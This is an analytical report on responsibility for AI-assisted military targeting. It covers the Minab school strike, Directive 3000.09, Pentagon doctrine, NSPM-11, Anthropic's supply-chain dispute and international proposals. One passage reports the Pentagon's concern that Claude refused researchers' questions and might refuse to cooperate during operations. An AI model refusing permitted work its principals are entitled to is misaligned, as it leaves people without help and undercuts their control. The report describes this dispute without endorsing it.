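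Some governments worried that the wording would place too heavy a burden on junior officers. When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it declared that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level and above, though it withdrew the declaration in 2005. The treaty does not mention rank, so a sergeant who in practice decides which buildings go on a target list is arguably planning an attack.

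The same reasoning applies to some people who configure software. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so an engineer who builds a general vehicle detector two years before a war is not planning an attack. An intelligence officer who sets the threshold for tonight's targets is much closer to planning, because her choice determines which sites the force will attack. A contractor who changes the ranking at headquarters' request the day before a campaign opens falls between the two. His change may determine which 300 of 1,000 sites aircraft will strike, but he has no authority to order an attack and may not know what any of the sites are.

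A sensible test is whether someone made a choice for a particular operation that determined what the force attacked or how it verified targets. International courts have said little about this, and a prosecutor would still have to prove the contractor's state of mind.

Even if the contractor has no duties under Article 57, the officers who use his ranking still have to do everything feasible to verify the targets, so they need to find out what he changed. The state also remains responsible if its forces fail to take precautions, whoever wrote the software.

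Victims have little legal recourse against a system's makers. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued companies that helped build Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the claim in 1992 because the deaths resulted from combat. A maker can still be morally responsible for a fault it should have found.

### Responsibility by contribution

A fairer allocation starts from what each person contributed, what they could have known and what they could have changed.

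| Contribution | What the contributor answers for | What they needed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Whether it was lawful and worth the expected harm | What achieving it would involve |
| Setting thresholds and constraints | Which errors they accepted and which checks they required | How often the tool fails in similar conditions |
| Supplying and maintaining data | Whether entries were accurate, dated and corrected | Who relied on the entries, and for what |
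| Building the software | Foreseeable faults, misleading displays and missing warnings | How staff really used it |
| Approving the attack | The checks that time and evidence allowed | What the target was and why it was on the list |
| Setting the tempo | Whether people had time for those checks | How long a careful review takes |

If an officer and an engineer could each have prevented an attack on a clinic, and both were careless, each may be fully to blame. Finding fault with the engineer does not reduce the officer's blame. Compensation has to be divided, because the victims' relatives should receive one sum and somebody has to decide who pays how much of it.

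Builders can contribute to an error long before anyone uses their product. Devitt gives the example of engineers who spend most of their time labelling military targets and very little labelling protected objects. Their software will be good at detecting launchers but poor at detecting clinics. If the armed force asked for that emphasis, its procurement officials share the responsibility.

A leader who sets the pace of targeting, for example by demanding a thousand targets by morning, is easy to overlook because he doesn't review individual targets. But suppose his staff tell him that a careful review takes thirty minutes and his schedule allows ten. If he keeps the schedule, he has chosen to skip most of the checking, and he shares responsibility for the errors it would have caught.

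When six groups share responsibility, all of them could escape blame, since each can point to the other five. An armed force can guard against this by recording the name of the person responsible for each contribution before it uses the tool. It also needs one person who understands how the contributions fit together, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires.

### The dispute over Minab

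The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school in Minab and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission thought the US was reckless, not just negligent, in failing to update the targeting databases and confirm what the building was, because it knew of the risk.

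American officials have come close to admitting the strike without formally accepting responsibility. Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Pete Hegseth has said that the US would "never target civilian targets" (MyJoyOnline, *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*). The State Department told reporters that it gave the findings no credibility because the US had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over its alleged bias (Gulf News).

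None of this rebuts the finding of recklessness, which did not require the mission to show that anyone wanted to kill children. The mission called the school the "intended point of impact", meaning that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Whoever aimed them may still have believed it was a military building.

The mission has stronger evidence of who fired than of what anyone knew. Only the US had Tomahawk missiles in this war, and survivors said the school was struck twice. But American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings, so it had to infer what they knew. The mission is also not a court, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than reasonable grounds.

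On the public evidence, the case for state responsibility is the clearest. American forces very probably carried out the strike. They could have checked the site, which was fixed, and commercial imagery showed that it had become a school. A court could find the United States responsible without knowing which officer failed to check.

A prosecutor would need to identify a particular person who knew of the risk, not just show that "the US" was aware of it. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the officers who approved the target may have seen only the outdated entry, and a prosecutor cannot normally combine one person's knowledge with another person's act. If the mission is right that the US had intelligence placing a commander at the school, somebody had probably considered the site's current use shortly before the strike, and that person would find it harder to claim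 ignorance.

The leaders who set the tempo and the officials who decided which checks to require probably bear the most moral responsibility. The leaders reportedly demanded an overwhelming first assault on a date they chose, when they could have delayed striking fixed targets that had not been checked.

In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to his cuts in civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the resolution. The resolution is a political accusation, and its supporters would have to show that the missing staff would probably have examined the site. The claim that Hegseth made such errors more likely is easier to defend.

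The agencies that maintained the target database also bear considerable responsibility, because they had years to connect it to the tool where the analyst had recorded the changes. The analyst bears less if official procedure was to use that tool. No public evidence shows whether the officer who approved the strike was careless or was a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

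Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denies responsibility for flaws in the intelligence. The denial is reasonable for the outdated entry, which the company did not write. But a software maker is also responsible for how its product presents old entries and for what it tells users about the checks the product performs. If Palantir knew that some officers expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, it should have corrected them. If it did not know and had no reason to suspect this, the main fault lies with whoever trained those officers. The functions Palantir added after the strike do not prove that it was negligent before. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

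### The records an investigation would need

Most of these questions turn on what particular people knew before the strike.

| Question about Minab | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did leaders know that the schedule left too little time? | The order for the opening assault, planning timetables, and any written warnings from staff |
| Who decided which checks were compulsory? | Vetting rules, exemptions, and decisions about cutting staff |
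| Who knew that the building had changed? | The database's edit history, and a log of who read the analyst's remarks |
| Was there intelligence about a commander at the school? | The original report, its date, and the list of people who received it |
| What did users expect Maven to check? | Palantir's contract, training materials, and messages between the company and users |
| Did the approving officer have a fair chance to notice? | The strike file, the screen she saw, and how long she had it open |

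An independent military investigation that began in March has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Interviews are a weak substitute for records made at the time. People who have learned that a building was a school may honestly misremember how sure they had been that it wasn't one, and they have reasons to protect themselves.

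Congress may not get the answers soon. The House's draft provision would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. Officials say the inquiry has been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon calls it ongoing, which would keep the 30 days from starting. The committee would not have to publish the report.

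Criminal courts face further obstacles. National courts or the International Criminal Court could use the mission's findings, but neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. To hear a case, the ICC would normally need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called on the US itself to investigate the strike as a war crime. The US government, which holds the records, would then decide whether to prosecute its own officers.

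Some of the evidence may already be hard to recover. Palantir has changed Maven since February, so an investigator who opened the Minab file in it today might see warnings that the approving officer never saw. Investigators can establish what she could have noticed only if the military saved the software version, the data and the screen as they were when she approved the strike.

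## What official rules leave to people

The best-known American rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, probably did not require the officer who approved the Minab strike to check Maven's recommendation in any particular way. The directive governs weapons, and Maven only recommends targets. Most other published rules either have the same gap or apply general principles to tools that make recommendations.

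### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of a 2012 directive, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines terms such as "fielding" and "operating state", but not "appropriate".

This requirement mainly concerns design. A weapon that gives an officer a clear picture, a full minute and a cancel button may satisfy it even if she doesn't use the minute to review the decision. Other provisions require training, and require those who authorise or operate a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

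The directive is much more exact about what counts as selecting a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who picks out three tanks on a ridge has therefore selected the targets. If she sets the weapon to attack any tank of that model it finds, the weapon selects the targets, which makes it autonomous.

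The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve one before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Some weapons need no such approval, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

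People also have to decide how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks consistent with achieving the mission, explicitly not the lowest possible level, and gives no number. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so officials may make a judgement about acceptable harm years before a commander uses the weapon.

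Outsiders can hardly check any of this. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) reported that officials were still sharing little information.

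### Software outside the directive

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so whether it covers targeting software may depend on where the software is installed. It lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The directive's rules on testing, training and screen design apply to software that does this inside a missile launcher. They may not apply to headquarters software that does it for every launcher in the region, although a mistake there could affect far more attacks. The directive does not settle whether headquarters software belongs to the weapons it serves, but a lawyer could argue that it does, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system.

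CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, even though the decision to strike increasingly comes from the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes extending the definition to any "agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

That definition would cover a future Maven that launched attacks by itself, but not today's Maven, in which a person approves each strike. CSIS also uses a much broader definition, which would apply the directive to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This would include a tool that only ranks targets, and perhaps one that only translates intercepted messages. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two definitions. CSIS wants the change partly so that the United States can adopt autonomy faster,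 and is not proposing to restrict these tools.

Others want a smaller change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Unlike directives, which impose requirements, doctrine describes how forces should normally work. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The document is not classified, but the public knows about it only through Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed the changes. The Straits Times carried their account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

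A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

Whether an officer must start each attack herself or only monitor attacks started by software matters most when she is busy. If she leaves her screen for four minutes to help a wounded colleague, no attacks start in a system that needs her to start them, but when she is only monitoring, her silence counts as consent and the software can keep starting attacks.

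The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise such systems. If the Pentagon built one and the software counted as part of a weapon system, three senior officials would normally have to approve it, because it would fit Directive 3000.09's description of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. An appendix makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use. This is the closest any of the American texts comes to the division between means and objectives, because priorities and effects largely concern what a commander wants to achieve. But a commander can be responsible for a priority list that software wrote and she never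 changed.

### The June memorandum and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum does not name any targeting decision that a person must make. It requires the update to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. Under its passage on accountability, commanders and agency heads answer for obligations about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not for the choice of targets. It also requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives". Like the division, this definition treats the objectives as something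 the system receives, but it does not specify who gives them.

The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had included one of the few American rules specifically for decision-support systems. The rule barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the work.

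In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire involving weapons or targeting recommendations.

By late November, about eleven weeks after the deadline, no updated directive seemed to be publicly available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It has started reorganising without waiting for the new rules. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

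### Limits set by suppliers

A company can also reserve decisions for people by refusing to sell its software for certain uses. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far such limits can go.

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic argued the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026.

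The Pentagon's main worry was that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon supported this worry in court with two examples. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had told the government that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. CSIS makes a related argument that the military should own software that directs forces, so that a chief executive's decisions cannot affect it.

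The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a supplier. On the other side, a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Designating the company went further than switching suppliers, because it also affects contractors who use Claude in their military work. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies cannot keep promises about safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation.

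The courts have split because the government issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not have to show under that law that Anthropic meant any harm.

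Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands unless Anthropic wins there.

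The June memorandum turns the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The White House is reasonably concerned about software that stops working in battle, but the rule could also make it harder for a supplier to enforce a limit that the Pentagon had agreed to.

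The dispute over targeting is narrow, because Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned only the final decision to use force. The US military used Claude in Maven during the Iran war. Even if the company had won on every point, an officer could still have accepted, without reading it, a list of targets that Claude helped write.

### The Red Cross and SIPRI

According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict all others. The ban on targeting people is a side-constraint of the kind discussed earlier, because it would apply however accurate the weapon was.

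The Red Cross distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports the Red Cross's view that using AI only for intelligence analysis does not necessarily make a system an autonomous weapon. In its own papers on military AI, the Red Cross has argued that decision-support systems may inform the legal judgements behind an attack but should not replace the people who make them.

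The Red Cross view leaves people somewhat more to decide than the division between means and objectives does. Whether an object in a field is a working enemy tank is almost entirely a question of fact, so under the division, sufficiently accurate software may settle it. On the Red Cross view, a person may rely on the software to recognise the tank but must still judge whether it is a lawful target. A rule organised around legal duties is easier for a military lawyer to apply, because the lawyer already knows the duties and doesn't have to separate means from objectives.

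Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons and decision-support systems for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, partly to recommend policy responses to both. They note that a mistake by a decision-support system, unlike one by an autonomous weapon, does harm only if a person acts on it.

That difference is a reason to regulate autonomous weapons and decision-support tools differently. There might be no further human decision after an autonomous weapon is activated, so the rules have to limit in advance where it operates, for how long and against what kinds of target. With a tool that only recommends, a person still decides, and the rules have to protect that decision, for instance by limiting how old the evidence can be and how many targets one officer can review in a shift.

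Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might already cover both. It obliges states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a "means or method", but a state can review it anyway.

### Britain, NATO and nuclear weapons

Britain's published policy covers more than the American directive. Its 2022 statement on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as vague as the American one. But the Ministry of Defence's detailed 2024 rules cover AI across the armed forces, including decision-support systems. They require defence organisations to assess the ethical risks of the AI they use and appoint a senior officer to answer for its responsible use. An inspector could at least ask to see the assessment and speak to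 the officer.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They also apply to tools that make recommendations, such as the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. None of the principles specifies which decisions a person must make, and each member country largely judges its own compliance.

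Governments have been most definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement does not stop a leader from asking a language model for advice on that decision. In simulated crises, the models tested gave different advice even when nothing relevant had changed.

### The Geneva conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The experts will also recommend its legal form, so it is undecided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

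Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but many governments wanted more. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty to be finished by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews.

As officials described it, the mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. States agreed in September on basic elements for defining these weapons, and the usual definition excludes tools that only recommend attacks. The experts could discuss such tools when they consider what human control requires, but nobody has asked them to write rules for the tools.

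They will also have to deal with weapons that are hard to classify as autonomous or not. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India, a *New York Times* investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station, and that its onboard software then apparently chose what to hit, probably some propane tanks. The drone was autonomous if the target was the tanks, because the software selected them. If the target was the station, people selected it and the software only chose the point of impact.

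The attack also fits a crude version of the division, in which people choose the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. If the station was purely civilian, the main wrong was the human decision to attack it, and no rule about which tasks software may do would have protected the people there.

### Whether any rule follows the division

| Rule or proposal | Decision it reserves | For whom | How to check compliance |
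|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether to field an autonomous weapon; what a semi-autonomous one attacks | Senior officials; operators | Approval files, waivers and test results |
| April 2026 doctrine | Priorities, effects and timing | Commanders | Compare their written orders with the software's lists |
| June 2026 memorandum | No particular targeting decision | The chain of command, in general | Contracts show what suppliers can disable, but not who chose a target |
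| Red Cross proposals | Legal judgements, and any choice to target people | Planners and commanders | Weapon reviews and strike files |
| British policy | Depends on the context | Operators and commanders, with a named senior officer answerable | Risk assessments |
| NATO principles | None specified | Each member's forces | Mostly self-assessment |
| Geneva mandate | None yet | Nobody yet | Nothing to check yet |
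| Anthropic's limit on weapons | The final decision to use force | A person in the military | Contract terms; on classified networks a supplier may see little |

None of these follows the division. Directive 3000.09 and Anthropic's limit set the boundary at selecting a target or using force, whichever kind of reasoning leads to it. This is sometimes stricter than the division. If a commander orders a weapon to block a road by destroying any one of three empty bridges, and nobody cares which, choosing between them is pure means-ends reasoning. The directive would still treat a weapon that made the choice as autonomous, unless the operator had selected the three bridges as a group.

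More often, the rules are looser than the division, which requires a person to decide whether a list of 1,000 targets should prioritize military value or civilian safety. The directive and Anthropic's limit let whoever configures the software make that choice. The April doctrine holds a commander responsible for the choice but doesn't require her to make it herself.

The rules stop where they do for a practical reason. An engineer can test whether software can fire by itself, but such a test can't show whether a commander really chose the order of a list, because that depends on what she did at the time. An inspector could still establish a good deal by asking when she approved the sorting rule and which alternatives she saw.

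The Pentagon could allow some outside checking without revealing anything about a particular weapon. Each year it could publish how many systems officials approved, refused and exempted by waiver under Directive 3000.09. For decision-support systems, it could tell congressional committees what share of recommendations officers rejected and how long they typically spent on each one.
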